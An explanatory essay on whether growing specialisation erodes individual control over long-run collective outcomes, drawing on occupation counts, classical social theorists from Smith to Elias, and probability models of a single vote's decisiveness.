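# Does increasing social specialisation erode individual control over long-run collective outcomes?

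## What specialisation and control mean here

Specialisation is the division of a society's work into narrower roles, so that each person produces little of what they use. It brings interdependence, in which people or groups need what others produce or decide. Both have grown a great deal since the first cities, and social theorists have argued about their effects on people since the eighteenth century. One question in that debate is whether people in more specialised societies have less control over the features of their society that last for generations, such as its institutions, technologies and values. The rise of AI has renewed interest in this question, because machines that do people's work would change who depends on whom.

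A woman in a foraging band of about thirty can find food, make most of her tools and put up a shelter. When the band has to move, she argues with the other adults for a camp near the river, and there is a fair chance that the band goes where she wants. A man in a country of 50 million fits kitchens for a living and relies for light and heat on a power grid that he could neither build nor repair. He votes every few years, but his vote will almost certainly never settle an election. The two societies differ in size, government and machinery as well as in their division of labour, and most of the woman's decisions had effects that lasted only weeks, so the comparison does not show that specialisation has reduced the man's control over long-run outcomes.

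### Counting occupations

*Urbanism and the division of labour in the Roman Empire* (Hanson, Ortman and Lobo, 2017) defines a person's specialisation as doing fewer tasks and relying on others for the rest. Researchers can't observe this directly for most of history, so they usually count distinct occupations.

The longest series of role counts comes from Carmel (2023), who asks in *Human societal development* whether human societies are becoming something like organisms. Carmel estimates that Palaeolithic bands of about 25 to 40 people had two to four roles, based on archaeological signs of hunting, gathering and some toolmaking. The first Mesopotamian city-states, between 5,800 and 5,100 years ago, had more than ten, judging by town quarters devoted to pottery, textiles and metal, and a carved vase that shows officers, clerks and weavers. For Egypt about 3,900 years ago, one text describes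 20 trades, and other writings from the period bring the total above 60.

Lewis (2020), in *Labour specialization in the Athenian economy*, puts the lowest plausible number of full-time occupations in classical Athens and its territory at 162, based on a sceptical reading of the evidence. Stewart (2023), in *How to Get a Job in Classical Athens*, says the same chapter lists around 200 possible occupations, in a city with some 30,000 adult male citizens. Hanson and colleagues count about 700 for the whole Roman Empire. Historians can rarely tell which of the 700 existed in a particular town, so Hanson and colleagues counted craft and trade associations in Roman inscriptions as a substitute.

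Modern counts are the hardest to pin down. Carmel credits the US Bureau of Labor Statistics with a list of 5,412 occupations, but *What's New in the 2018 SOC* (2017), the Bureau's guide to the official classification, lists 867 detailed occupations grouped into 459 broad ones. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) puts the Census Bureau's index of the job titles people write on their census forms at roughly 30,000. Compared with Lewis's count of 162 for ancient Athens, the United States has about three times as many occupations if we count the 459 broad groups, or nearly two hundred times as many if we count the 30,000 job titles. The larger ratio is probably nearer the truth, because a list of trades gathered from ancient texts is more like a list of job titles than a statistician's broad groups, but it would be unwise to rely on either.

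Autor and colleagues also give a figure of roughly 30,000 titles in the index for every decade from 1930 to 2018, yet they estimate that most Americans now work in specialities added after 1940. Fingernail technicians were added in 2000 and solar photovoltaic electricians in 2018. The work changed far more than the number of titles did, so the raw count is poor evidence that American jobs kept getting narrower.

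Roles are also hard to count at the other end of the scale. In *Cultural evolution, social ratcheting and the evolution of human division of labour*, Vinicius, Rizzo and colleagues (2025) point out that hunter-gatherers in Central Africa have public speakers, song composers, ritual runners, elephant hunters as distinct from ordinary hunters, and healers who deal only with infants or only with sorcery. That is already more than four roles, and some, such as song composing, leave no archaeological trace, so Carmel's figure for the Palaeolithic is best read as a minimum. But a healer who still finds most of her own food is hardly specialised in the sense that matters here. Vinicius and colleagues note that people can have different specialities without depending on one another. They argue that human societies are distinctive because their specialists cannot go back to managing alone.

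The counts support a large rise from foraging bands to cities to industrial countries, but not an exact multiple. The rise has not been steady.

### What grows alongside specialisation

Larger societies tend to be more specialised, and Hanson and colleagues offer a simple model of why. Suppose a settlement has *F* tasks that somebody must do. A person living alone would have to do all of them. A person with *k* contacts who can supply goods or services needs to do only a fraction, so their own range of tasks, *d*, is proportional to *F*/*k*. Bigger settlements are denser, so contacts increase with population *N*. In the model, they increase as *N* to the power *δ*, where *δ* is between 1/6 and 1/3. In a town ten times as large, each resident's range of tasks is therefore between a third and a half smaller. The Roman associations fit this pattern reasonably well.

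Because of this link, researchers often use population as a proxy for specialisation. This is a serious problem for any argument about control, because the kitchen fitter's vote would count for just as little in a country of 50 million subsistence farmers. If he has less say than the forager because there are more voters, the cause is population size, not the division of labour.

Specialisation also does not always keep pace with the size of a society. Carmel finds no sign of increasing specialisation in the growing settlements of the Neolithic Levant, some of which, such as Jericho, may have held two or three thousand people. Over the past 12,000 years, the largest political unit grew about ten-million-fold, while the number of occupations grew perhaps a thousandfold.

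Hierarchy is also distinct from specialisation. A peasant who grows his own food and builds his own house may still have no voice in public affairs because a king holds the power. Yet many comparisons of simple and complex societies track government and population. *Scaling human sociopolitical complexity*, for instance, compares the Hadza of Tanzania, about 1,000 people who live in shifting bands of around 20, with the United States, which has 327 million people and tiers of local and higher government. The comparison shows differences in population and levels of authority, but little about how specialised anyone's work is.

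Specialisation can also decrease without technology becoming simpler. *Inefficiencies in the division of labour in human societies* (Diehl and Preisendörfer, 2025) reports that car makers have divided assembly work less finely since the 1980s, partly because bored workers quit or stayed at home. Cars did not become simpler over that period. Diehl and Preisendörfer conclude that there is no "iron law" of increasing specialisation, whatever the trend over centuries.

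### Three conditions for control

Control is harder to define than specialisation. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that most writing about losing control to AI never explains what control is. They propose that an agent has control if it can set attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and can reliably achieve them. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which happens whatever anyone does, and a lottery winner didn't control the draw, because luck is not a reliable method. They add that control is always relative to a particular agent and level of goal. If a driver loses control of a truck, for example, the delivery company may still deliver the goods.

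Individual control here means one person's ability to change an outcome in a direction they intend. Control over a long-run outcome requires that the person's act makes a difference, that they can foresee the direction of that difference, and that the effect lasts.

Each of them can fail while the others hold. For example, a town council of nine might vote by simple majority on whether to build a new road, and one councillor might want the road because she thinks it will bring trade to the town centre.

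- *No difference.* The road passes by seven votes to two. It brings the trade she expected and is still in use a century later, but the council would have built it without her.
- *No foresight.* The other eight split evenly and her vote decides the matter. The road then carries shoppers off to a bigger town nearby, and the centre never recovers. She changed her town for good, in a direction she would have hated.
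- *No lasting effect.* Her vote decides the matter and trade picks up just as she predicted. Two years later a new council closes the road and the shops go back to what they were.

Chin and colleagues argue that someone who watches how a system responds, and intervenes in ways that reliably bring about what they want, has meaningful if imperfect control over it. This is their answer to some social theorists' view that such control is a fantasy, because a political system follows its own internal logic and people outside it can disturb it but never direct it. Chin and colleagues' definition seems right, but no definition can settle how often anyone achieves such control over generations.

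The seven-to-two vote also shows how individual control differs from collective control. None of the seven changed the result alone, but together they chose a road and got one. Collective control is a group's ability to choose an outcome and bring it about by acting together. A society could have a great deal of it while each member has almost no individual control. Conversely, a dictator may control what happens in a country whose people have no collective control.

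Control over one's own life is different from control over collective outcomes. Carmel describes two long-standing views of what complex societies do to individuals. One is that they bring safety, food, education and freedom. The other is that they regulate people ever more tightly and turn them into parts of a machine. Carmel suspects that both are true of the same process, which is plausible, but most of the evidence on either side concerns how people live, not what they decide together. The kitchen fitter may have chosen his trade, his wife and his religion, and may expect to live to eighty, without having any influence on his country's course. One personal freedom, the freedom to leave, does affect collective affairs. A few foragers who fell out with their band could in principle start another, because they had most of the skills they needed. Carmel argues that the residents of a city-state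 could not, but this rests on reasoning about their skills, since no data exist on how often anyone tried.

The distinction between steering power and blocking power also matters a good deal for specialised societies. Steering power is the ability to move a collective outcome in a chosen direction. Blocking power is the ability to stop or disrupt a process by withholding one's part in it. If the council had needed a unanimous vote, any member could have stopped the road, but no member alone could have chosen its route. Similarly, the engineers at a power station can black out a city, but this doesn't by itself let them decide what the city will build next.

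Blocking can turn into steering when other people will make concessions to restart the process. This gives the people who can block it leverage, the influence that comes from being needed by those who hold power. Leverage depends on replaceability, or how easily another person or a machine could provide the same contribution. Specialisation might well give certain workers more power to block while leaving nearly everyone with less power to steer, so evidence about strikes and evidence about elections can point in opposite directions without contradicting each other.

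### The baseline problem

The woman in the foraging band meets two of the three conditions when she argues about the camp. Her voice makes a difference, and she knows what it is like to live by the river. But the band will soon move on and the effect of her choice will end, so the decision in which she has the largest say is not about a long-run outcome.

Some decisions by small groups did have lasting effects. Polynesian settlers who reached Rapa Nui in the twelfth or thirteenth century determined where their descendants would live for hundreds of years. But although a forager had a large say in what her group did, the group had little influence over the long run. Most of what shaped its world over generations was beyond anyone's control, including the climate, disease, the movements of neighbouring groups, and the spread of farming, which eventually displaced foraging across most of the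 planet.

A loss of control means having less control than earlier people had. The kitchen fitter can't do much about an epidemic, but neither could a forager. His country now has vaccines and a health service, which give people some control over epidemics, and officials and researchers hold most of it. He could therefore have a tiny share of the control people now have, yet at least as much control as the forager had. Only a fall in the amount would be a loss in the ordinary sense, but a small share is still worth worrying about because it leaves him exposed to other people's decisions.

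Chin and colleagues mention a blunter version of this point from the debate over AI, that humanity cannot lose control it never had. That claim is too broad, since people plainly do control some things at some levels, but it is fair to ask anyone who claims a loss to say who had control, over what, and when. It is uncertain how much say even the forager had within her own group. Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, challenge the common belief that all early humans lived in small, mobile and fairly equal bands. If many of them lived under powerful leaders, individuals had less control to begin with than the forager example suggests.

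Specialisation, or something that grows with it, might change a person's control over long-run outcomes through four mechanisms. The simplest is dilution among many people. The more people share in a decision, the less often any one person's act makes the difference. The second is loss of understanding, which weakens foresight, because someone who knows one trade thoroughly may know very little about the system their vote or work affects. The third, leverage from being needed, works in the individual's favour, since rulers and employers who cannot do without people's work have a reason to give them something for it, which may include a say. The fourth, competition that punishes deviation, affects whether a person's influence lasts. A firm or state that departs from what succeeds may lose out to rivals that don't, and whatever its members chose then disappears with it.

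## Arguments from social theory

The worry that specialisation reduces people's understanding dates back at least to the Scottish Enlightenment. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith praised the division of labour for making workers much more productive, but later, when discussing which schools the state should support, he described how it might harm their minds.

### The narrow worker

Smith's argument goes roughly like this:

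1. As the division of labour advances, most working people come to spend their lives on a few simple operations, often only one or two.
2. Most people's understanding develops through their ordinary work.
3. Someone who repeats the same operation with the same result rarely meets a difficulty, and so loses the habit of thinking his way out of one.
4. Unless the government does something about it, then, most people in a commercial society will become unable to judge the great interests of their country.

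Smith compared this worker with men in societies of hunters and herders, who did many kinds of work and could each form a tolerable opinion of how well their chiefs were doing. Nobody in those societies had a very refined understanding, whereas a few people in commercial society did, because they had the leisure to study everyone else's occupations. But Smith thought their abilities might do little for good government unless they happened to hold the right positions. He was describing a failure of foresight, like that of the councillor whose road drew shoppers away.

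Smith did not think the decline was inevitable. He wanted a small school in every parish, cheap enough for a common labourer, where children would learn to read, write and do accounts, with some geometry and mechanics instead of the usual smattering of Latin. The public would pay part of the master's salary but never all of it, because a master with a guaranteed income would soon neglect his work. Smith also wanted people to pass an examination before they could set up a trade in a town. He credited Scotland's parish schools with teaching almost all the common people there to read. He wanted education partly for the sake of public order, since he expected educated people to see through factions and superstition, but also to respect their superiors and be less likely to oppose the government without good cause.

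Recent evidence counts against the premise that specialisation narrows people's work. In *The Division of Rationalized Labor*, the sociologist Michelle Jackson (2025) finds that an American database of occupations lists sixteen main tasks for people who draw wire, the modern successors of Smith's pin makers. These include testing products, keeping an inventory and making minor repairs to machines. She argues that workers across the economy have been taking on more kinds of task, which is the opposite of what the classical theorists predicted and fits what Diehl and Preisendörfer found among car makers. More varied work doesn't fully resolve the concern about workers' judgement, though, because the tasks in a wire mill give a worker plenty to think about but don't teach her whether her country should join a currency union.

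The French sociologist Émile Durkheim rejected broad education as a remedy. In *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893), he argued that it would make narrow work harder to bear, because people used to thinking broadly would resent being confined to a single task. He thought a worker needed only to see that her task served some purpose beyond itself, even if she understood little of the society around her. That may be enough for her self-respect, but she needs to understand more of her society to vote on a question such as whether to go to war.

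Adam Ferguson made a broader version of the argument in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), nine years before Smith. He wrote that tradesmen who knew nothing outside their trade could preserve and enlarge their country without thinking about its interests. Similarly, a government clerk could do his job well by following established forms, "like the parts of an engine", and understand as little of the whole as the tradesmen did.

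Ferguson held two views that are hard to reconcile about whether anyone understands a specialised society as a whole. Sometimes he suggested that the general may gain the understanding that the soldier loses, and that the statesman may have a broad view that the people he uses lack. If so, specialisation moves control from many people to a few. But he also wrote that the arrangements of commercial nations arose from successive improvements by people who had no sense of their general effect, and that nobody could have planned the result or could fully understand it afterwards. In that case, not even the statesman has control.

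Ferguson's main historical evidence was Athens. He claimed that the Athenians managed both government and war worse once these became separate professions. He did not compare Athens with a city where this had not happened, and Athens also suffered a plague and lost a long war to Sparta, either of which could explain much of the decline. The city already had many specialised trades when its citizens governed themselves by assembly. Ferguson knew this but thought the results were poor. He believed that people who spent their lives earning a living might be fit to choose their leaders but were unfit to command, so his argument against specialisation was also an argument against letting working people rule.

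### A share too small to see

Even a citizen with perfect judgement might find that it made no difference. Benjamin Constant, in *The Liberty of Ancients Compared with that of Moderns*, a lecture he gave in Paris in 1819, argued that modern people could not have the kind of liberty that citizens had enjoyed in Sparta or Rome. That liberty consisted in taking a constant and direct part in government. He gave four reasons why it had gone:

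- The larger a country is, the less each citizen matters in it.
- Free people no longer have slaves to do their work, so they lack the leisure for daily debate.
- Trade keeps people busy all the time, whereas war left long intervals with nothing to do.
- Trade also makes people fond of running their own affairs.

Constant argued that the modern individual, "lost in the multitude", almost never perceives any influence of his own. He concluded that governments must not ask people to sacrifice their private freedom for a share in power.

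The point about size is again about dilution, but the points about slavery and trade are closer to specialisation. When free people fill every occupation, they can't spend the day in the public square, as Constant believed 20,000 Athenians did. The Athenians could do so only because slaves, who had no say, did much of the work, so a fair comparison with the present would have to count the slaves too.

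Constant thought that modern citizens had gained a great deal in exchange for their loss of control over collective affairs. An ancient citizen helped to decide on war and peace, but the community watched and restrained him in almost everything he did in private life. In Sparta a musician could not add a string to his lyre without offending the magistrates. A modern citizen can choose his trade and religion and travel freely. These gains give him more control over his own life, so they don't cancel the collective loss, although someone might reasonably prefer them. Constant also believed that trade gave private people leverage over their rulers, because owners can hide money or send it abroad and governments need credit. This leverage mostly benefits people who have money.

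Constant's solution to the shortage of time was representation. Poor men look after their own business, he said, while rich men hire stewards. A busy nation should likewise hire representatives, watch them closely and dismiss them if they betray its trust. He feared that people absorbed in private life would not bother to keep watch. Levy (2019), in *Two Hundred Years of the Liberty of the Moderns*, stresses the lecture's warning that people who hand politics over to a strongman will find that their private freedom depends on him as well. Readers who know the lecture only as a celebration of private freedom tend to miss this warning.

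The comparison with stewards is imperfect because a landowner can dismiss his steward on his own, whereas a voter is one of several million joint owners and can dismiss a representative only if a great many others agree. Representation may give the nation control over its government, but each citizen's share of that control remains as small as Constant said, so the voter also has less reason than the landowner to stay informed.

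### Joint power that nobody directs

Constant's citizens have little influence one by one, but together they can still decide. Marx and Engels (1932), in *The German Ideology*, denied even this of societies with an unplanned division of labour. They wrote the manuscript in 1845 and 1846, although it did not appear in full until 1932. Put simply, their argument is:

1. People who divide their work can produce far more together than they could separately.
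2. They never agreed to work together in this way. The arrangement grew up unplanned, and each person has to stay in a particular line of work to make a living.
3. People can't direct a joint power that they never arranged and do not understand.
4. So their own joint power confronts them as an "alien force", and it governs them instead of the other way round.

Suppose a thousand weavers each buy a faster loom to earn a little more. The extra cloth lowers the price, and they all end up working just as hard for less money. Each made a sensible choice, but together they produced a result none of them wanted. The price would fall even if they understood the cloth market perfectly and had equal shares in it, because they have no way to decide together how much cloth to make. Later theories of autonomous technology apply similar reasoning to machines.

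Marx makes a different complaint in *Capital*. As Jackson summarises it, when many workers each contribute a fraction of a product, none of them has a clear claim to it, and the owner of the business takes the profit. The owner is in charge in this account, whereas in the weavers example the owner of a large mill is nearly as helpless as the weavers, because he will go bankrupt if he ignores the price of cloth.

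Marx and Engels wanted people under communism to take conscious control of production together and to give up fixed occupations. They imagined a person who could hunt in the morning, fish in the afternoon and write criticism after dinner. Giving up fixed occupations is hard to reconcile with running a power grid, which requires people with years of training. Marx and Engels also didn't explain how millions of people would reach a joint decision, in which each person's share would be as small as a voter's in Constant's France.

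The Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek agreed that nobody directs a market economy, and thought this was its great advantage. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) he pointed out that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is sailing half empty. Only the people on the spot have it, and it would often be out of date before they could report it to a planner. Prices let them use it anyway. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers around the world use less tin without hearing about the mine. Hayek argued that an economy that one person had to understand and direct could never be more complicated than that person could grasp.

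Hayek took the title of a later essay from Ferguson, who had written that nations stumble on institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". Ferguson meant this partly as a rebuke to human vanity, while Hayek used it to describe how people achieve things that are beyond any one of them.

Hayek also argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that the alternative was worse, because people who refuse to submit to the impersonal forces of the market end up submitting to other people, who must then decide whose aims count. This is a strong argument against planning a whole economy, but it has less force against joint control on a smaller scale. A parliament could limit the weavers' hours without understanding the entire cloth trade. A rise in the price of tin is a good reason to use less tin, but prices don't determine what sort of institutions a country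 should have in a hundred years.

### Experts and officials

Governments and firms coordinate many specialists through offices and rules rather than prices. In his posthumous *Economy and Society* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of how this affects control. A minister who has spent a few months on tax law faces officials who have spent their careers on it, and Weber compared such a minister to a dilettante facing experts. The officials can also withhold what they know. Yet each official has little freedom either, and Weber likened him to a cog in a machine whose route others have fixed. The public depends too heavily on the bureaucracy to get rid of it.

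Weber also noticed that a bureaucracy will work for almost anyone who gains control of it, so the system may be less locked in than it looks. An invading army need only replace the people at the top, and the rest will go on collecting taxes. Someone who does manage to control the officials therefore has far more power than any chief of a foraging band. Weber's remedy for Germany was a parliament with the right to investigate the administration, so that elected politicians could learn what the officials knew. His younger colleague Robert Michels doubted that the members of any large organisation could keep control of their leaders.

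Weber also rejected the idea that being needed is enough to give people power. If it were, he argued, slaves would have ruled the societies that depended on their labour. So power must require something more, such as the ability to refuse.

In his 1917 lecture "Science as a Vocation", Weber observed that a streetcar passenger usually has no idea how the streetcar moves, whereas a forager knows his own tools thoroughly. The passenger relies on the belief that he could find out if he wanted to. The kitchen fitter treats the power grid the same way. This hardly matters in daily life, because people can choose where to get off without understanding electric motors. It matters more when a city decides whether to build streetcars at all, because the fitter then has to work out which experts to believe and may have no good way of checking.

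### Autonomy and dependence

Durkheim wrote *The Division of Labour in Society* partly to explain how individuals can become more autonomous while depending more on society. He argued that where everyone does similar work, people hold similar beliefs and punish anyone who departs from them. When people specialise, their lives differ, and the beliefs they still share become fewer and more general. This leaves each person more room to think and act for herself. But she also needs more people for more things, and that need holds them together even though they have less in common. Jackson notes that Durkheim thought these bonds even more important than the extra output from specialisation.

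Durkheim's answer is about how much freedom people have in their own lives, but it could matter for collective outcomes too. Reformers may never argue for a change if their neighbours punish dissent. Tolerance at least lets them make their case, though that is far from enough to win it. Durkheim also thought that specialisation would divide people rather than unite them if birth or poverty forced them into unsuitable roles, or if industry changed faster than the rules for dealing with it.

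Georg Simmel, another German sociologist, reached a similar conclusion in *The Philosophy of Money* (1900). He observed that modern people depend on far more people than their ancestors did, but hardly at all on any particular person. A peasant with only one miller nearby has to stay on good terms with him, whereas a city dweller who dislikes her baker can go to another. No single supplier has much power over her as long as she can take her money elsewhere.

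But if she can easily replace the baker, the baker can probably manage without her, and her employer may find it just as easy to replace her. Being replaceable frees people from one another but also reduces their leverage. Simmel's reasoning also fails where there is only one supplier, as there usually is for a local power grid. Simmel himself had reservations about modern life, and in a 1903 essay on the city he described the individual as a mere cog in a vast organisation of things and powers.

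### Elias's games

The German sociologist Norbert Elias tried to explain how a society could become more equal while its members lost control of its course. According to van Krieken's *Norbert Elias and Process Sociology* (2001), Elias held that people act on intentions but their combined actions usually produce an outcome nobody planned, an idea van Krieken traces partly to Ferguson. Elias also treated power as a ratio between people rather than something some people own. He developed both ideas through a series of imaginary games in *What Is Sociology?* (1970).

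1. *Two players, very unequal.* A is much stronger than B. She can force him into particular moves, and she can also largely determine how the game goes. Even so, B has a little power, because A has to take some account of what he does.
2. *Two players, nearly equal.* B improves, or A gets worse. Each can now upset the other's plans, and the game takes a course that neither of them intended.
3. *One strong player against several.* If A plays each opponent separately, every new one takes up more of her attention. If the opponents unite, they may be stronger than she is, but if they quarrel she regains the advantage.
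4. *Two groups of similar strength.* Every move responds to earlier moves by several people and provokes more in return. Nobody can explain how the game reached its present state by looking at one player's moves.
5. *Many players on two tiers.* As numbers grow, players lose sight of the game as a whole. The group may break up, or a few leaders or representatives may form an upper tier and play on behalf of the rest. While the lower tier is weak, the leaders play mainly against one another.
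6. *Two tiers, with the lower one growing stronger.* Leaders now have to watch their rivals, their allies and their own followers all at once. The followers have more influence over the leaders than before, but the game has become so tangled that no leader or group can direct it. Further tiers tangle it more.

Elias thought that specialisation narrows gaps in power by making dependence more mutual. Rulers come to need officials, taxpayers and workers, who need them in return.

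A simpler example, not from Elias, shows what happens to each player. Suppose two people are pulling a raft across a pond with ropes, and the raft moves in the combined direction of their pulls. A has a strength of 9 and wants to go north, while B has a strength of 1 and wants to go east. The raft heads about six degrees east of due north, so A gets almost exactly what she wants. If each instead has a strength of 5, the raft goes north-east, towards a place that neither of them chose. B has gained influence and A has lost it, but control has not simply passed from A to B, because neither of them now steers the raft as A did at first.

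Finally, suppose ten people each pull with a strength of 1. They are equal, and B has a tenth of the total strength, the same share he started with.

Players can become more equal without gaining control, because equality depends on the gaps between them rather than on what each can bring about. Narrowing the gaps helps weak players at the expense of strong ones, but adding players reduces the share of everyone who already had some control. Elias's sequence combines the two changes, so it's easy to miss that B's share can rise and then fall again. Whether control has declined also depends on whose control we take as the starting point. A modern voter has far less control over his country than an absolute monarch had, but he may well have more than the monarch's stable boy, who had none.

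The ten can still reach a place they want if they agree on one, and Elias thought people might recover some control over the game as they came to understand it better. His games are a way of thinking about power and contain no measurements. Van Krieken describes Elias's work in general as a set of concepts for orienting research, which seems the right way to read the games. The games also can't separate the effects of specialisation from those of population, because in the later ones the number of players and their dependence on one another increase together.

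### What the theorists disagree about

Evidence could settle some of these disputes. Smith thought that narrow work makes people worse judges of public affairs, and researchers could test this by comparing what people in different jobs know, controlling for schooling. Evidence could also show whether ministers can control their officials, and whether generals gain the understanding that soldiers lose. Whether a whole society could direct its production, as Marx and Engels hoped, is partly a factual question, and Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge is a good reason to doubt that it could.

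No amount of evidence would settle some other disputes. Marx and Hayek could agree on exactly how a market works and what would be lost by planning the economy instead. Hayek would still call the undirected market freedom because people in it do not have to follow another person's plan, while Marx would see subjection because people do not govern what they have made together. Constant similarly disagreed with admirers of Sparta, who valued a share in sovereign power above a private life free from state interference.

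Durkheim and Simmel argued that specialisation gives people more freedom in their own lives, which hardly contradicts the pessimists' view of control over collective outcomes. Constant, for example, believed that modern people had more of this personal freedom, even though he thought the citizen's political influence had shrunk almost to nothing.

None of these writers thought that an ordinary member of a large, specialised society could steer it alone. They had much less evidence when they claimed or implied that people had once been able to do so. Smith's herders, Ferguson's savages and Constant's Spartans are all described as having a real say in public affairs, but none of the three writers measured how much say anyone in those societies had, or how long its effects lasted.

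## Formal models of one person's influence

Economists, political scientists and sociologists have built models for calculating how much influence one person has. The models leave out a great deal, but they help to distinguish influence lost through specialisation from influence lost because there are more people.

### The chance of casting the deciding vote

Suppose *N* other people vote for one of two candidates, where *N* is even. One more vote settles the election only if the others split exactly in half. The probability of this split depends on what we assume about the other voters.

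The American lawyer John Banzhaf assumed in 1965 that they vote like fair coins, independently of one another. The chance of a tie then follows in three steps:

1. *N* people can vote in 2^*N* ways, all equally likely.
2. The number of these ways that produce a tie is *N*!/((*N*/2)!)². With four voters it is 6 out of 16, so the chance of a tie is 37.5%.
3. For large *N*, Stirling's approximation, *n*! ≈ √(2π*n*)(*n*/e)^*n*, reduces the fraction to √(2/(π*N*)).

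The chance is about 8% when *N* is 100 and 0.08% when *N* is 1,000,000, so making the electorate 10,000 times larger makes the chance only 100 times smaller.

Now suppose nobody knows the balance of opinion. Each person votes for the first candidate with probability *p*, and *p* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Averaging the binomial formula over every value of *p* gives a probability of 1/(*N* + 1) that the candidate gets exactly *k* votes, whatever *k* is. A tie has the same probability, so the chance of casting the deciding vote is about 1/*N*.

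A deciding vote matters more when it affects more people, so a voter's expected influence is the chance of casting the deciding vote multiplied by the number of people affected. In this table, the number of people affected equals the number of voters.

| Other voters | Chance, fair coins | Expected influence | Chance, unknown balance | Expected influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 8 people | 1% | 1 person |
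| 10,000 | 0.8% | 80 people | 0.01% | 1 person |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08% | 800 people | 0.0001% | 1 person |

Expected influence grows with the square root of *N* with fair coins, but stays at one person with an unknown balance, however large the society is. The philosopher Zach Barnett uses the second result in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* (2020) to argue that voting is often worthwhile for someone who cares about everyone equally. He adds that turning up to vote is worth only half as much as the table implies, because a coin toss might have broken the tie the same way if the voter had stayed at home.

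Equal expected influence doesn't give the kitchen fitter as much control as the forager. If the balance of opinion is unknown each time, the forager, in a band of thirty, will decide about one question in thirty, so she may do it many times in her life. The fitter would have to live through some 50 million elections to decide one. His expected influence comes almost entirely from a tiny chance of having a very large effect. Chin and colleagues would not count that as control, for the same reason that a lottery winner doesn't control the draw.

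Nothing in either calculation refers to anyone's job, so this kind of dilution comes entirely from population.

### Estimates from real elections

Neither assumption describes a real electorate. If a million people each voted by flipping a fair coin, nearly every election would end with both candidates between 49.9% and 50.1%. Real voters also respond to the same news and economy, so their votes aren't independent.

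A small bias in the coins changes the result enormously. In *The Ethics of Voting* (2011), the philosopher Jason Brennan kept the coins independent but gave each a 50.5% chance of landing on one side. For an electorate of 122 million, the size of America's in 2004, the chance of a deciding vote fell to about 1 in 10^2,659, compared with about 1 in 14,000 for fair coins. Toby Ord, in *Casting the Decisive Vote* (2023), explains that independent coins produce an extremely narrow peak of likely results. Banzhaf put the peak exactly on a tie and Brennan put it slightly to one side, so Brennan had in effect assumed that the election would be close but not tied. On Brennan's figures, a single vote should almost never decide a large election, but in 1985 one vote in one province determined control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, where about 2.5 million people had voted. Brennan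 himself praised Barnett's critique of the coin model in *The Probability of Being Decisive and the Ethics of Voting* (2020) and wrote that people now generally use empirical estimates instead.

The best-known of these estimates comes from *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009), which uses polls from a week before the 2008 US presidential election. For each state, the paper multiplies the chance that the state would be necessary for victory by the chance that its vote would be tied in that case. An average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, the chance was about 1 in 10 million. Ord puts the average at about three times the 1/*N* baseline.

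The assumption that any balance is equally likely is also unrealistic, since hardly anyone expects a candidate to get 3% or 97%. With moderate changes to this assumption, the chance is still roughly proportional to 1/*N*. If *p* is equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the chance rises to about 5/*N*. But if everyone knows that *p* is between 52% and 56%, the chance falls practically to zero.

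Ord derives a lower bound from much weaker assumptions. Suppose the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak, and the underdog wins with probability *p*. At least one side of the tie doesn't contain the peak, so results on that side never become less likely as they approach the tie. The tie is therefore at least as likely as the average result on that side. That side has about *N*/2 possible results with a total probability of at least *p*, so the chance of a deciding vote is at least 2*p*/*N*. If the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, this is 1/(5*N*).

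Ord's minimum is of little use in a safe seat. Andrew Gelman, discussing Ord's argument in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), pointed out that the chance of a tie in California is far below 1 in 20 million, even though no more than about 20 million people vote there. This is consistent with Ord's formula, because the underdog in California has almost no chance of winning. In *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes* (2023), Liron and Enoch object to the assumption of a single peak. Suppose polls put a candidate on 52%, but there is a known risk that pollsters have missed a whole group of her opponent's supporters and she will get about 48%. Both results are then more likely than a tie. Liron and Enoch don't know how common such elections are, and nobody else seems to have measured it.

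Layers of representation can also reduce a voter's influence. Gelman and Katz (2001) proved in *How much does a vote count?* that if everyone votes by flipping a fair coin, simple majority rule gives voters the highest average chance of being decisive, and any system of blocs lowers it. In a direct vote among nine people, each has a 27% chance of being decisive. If they form three districts of three, a voter has a 50% chance of deciding her district, which has a 50% chance of deciding the result, so her chance falls to 25%. This loss is small compared with the effect of population, so Elias's extra tiers of players would not by themselves explain much of a voter's weakness.

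### Who pays for influence

Voting takes little effort, but organising a campaign or studying a policy takes much more. The American economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people in large groups have little reason to make that effort. Suppose a day's digging on a shared irrigation ditch costs a farmer £100 and adds £1,000 in total to the harvests of the farmers who use it. If five farmers share the gain equally, the one who digs gets £200 back, so he gains from digging even if nobody else does. If fifty share it, he gets back £20 and loses £80. Yet if all fifty dug for a day, each would be £900 better off.

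Olson concluded that large groups rarely act on a shared interest unless they can force members to contribute or offer them something that outsiders don't get. A few large firms can therefore organise more easily than millions of customers. In *Authority* (1981), the American sociologist James Coleman similarly predicted that surviving communes would mostly be small, or else rely on social norms or ideological fervour, because every member benefits as much from other people's work as from their own.

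Olson's argument is weaker when one person's benefit doesn't reduce another's. If a £100 flood siren is worth £20 to every household that can hear it, the buyer gets £20 of benefit whether there are five households or fifty. He still has no selfish reason to buy it alone, but a larger group doesn't make his position worse.

The American economist Anthony Downs applied the same reasoning to knowledge in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Suppose electing the better candidate is worth £1,000 to a voter who has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election. Finding out which candidate is better is then worth a tenth of a penny to her, so she may sensibly not bother, a choice known as rational ignorance. Schooling might help Smith's worker, whose narrow work left him unable to judge public affairs. But Downs's voter may already be able to judge them, so more schooling wouldn't give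 her a reason to find out which candidate is better.

But if she cares about a million other people who would each gain £1,000, the same one-in-a-million chance is worth £1,000 to her, which easily justifies a few evenings' reading. Rational ignorance therefore depends on people being selfish as well as numerous.

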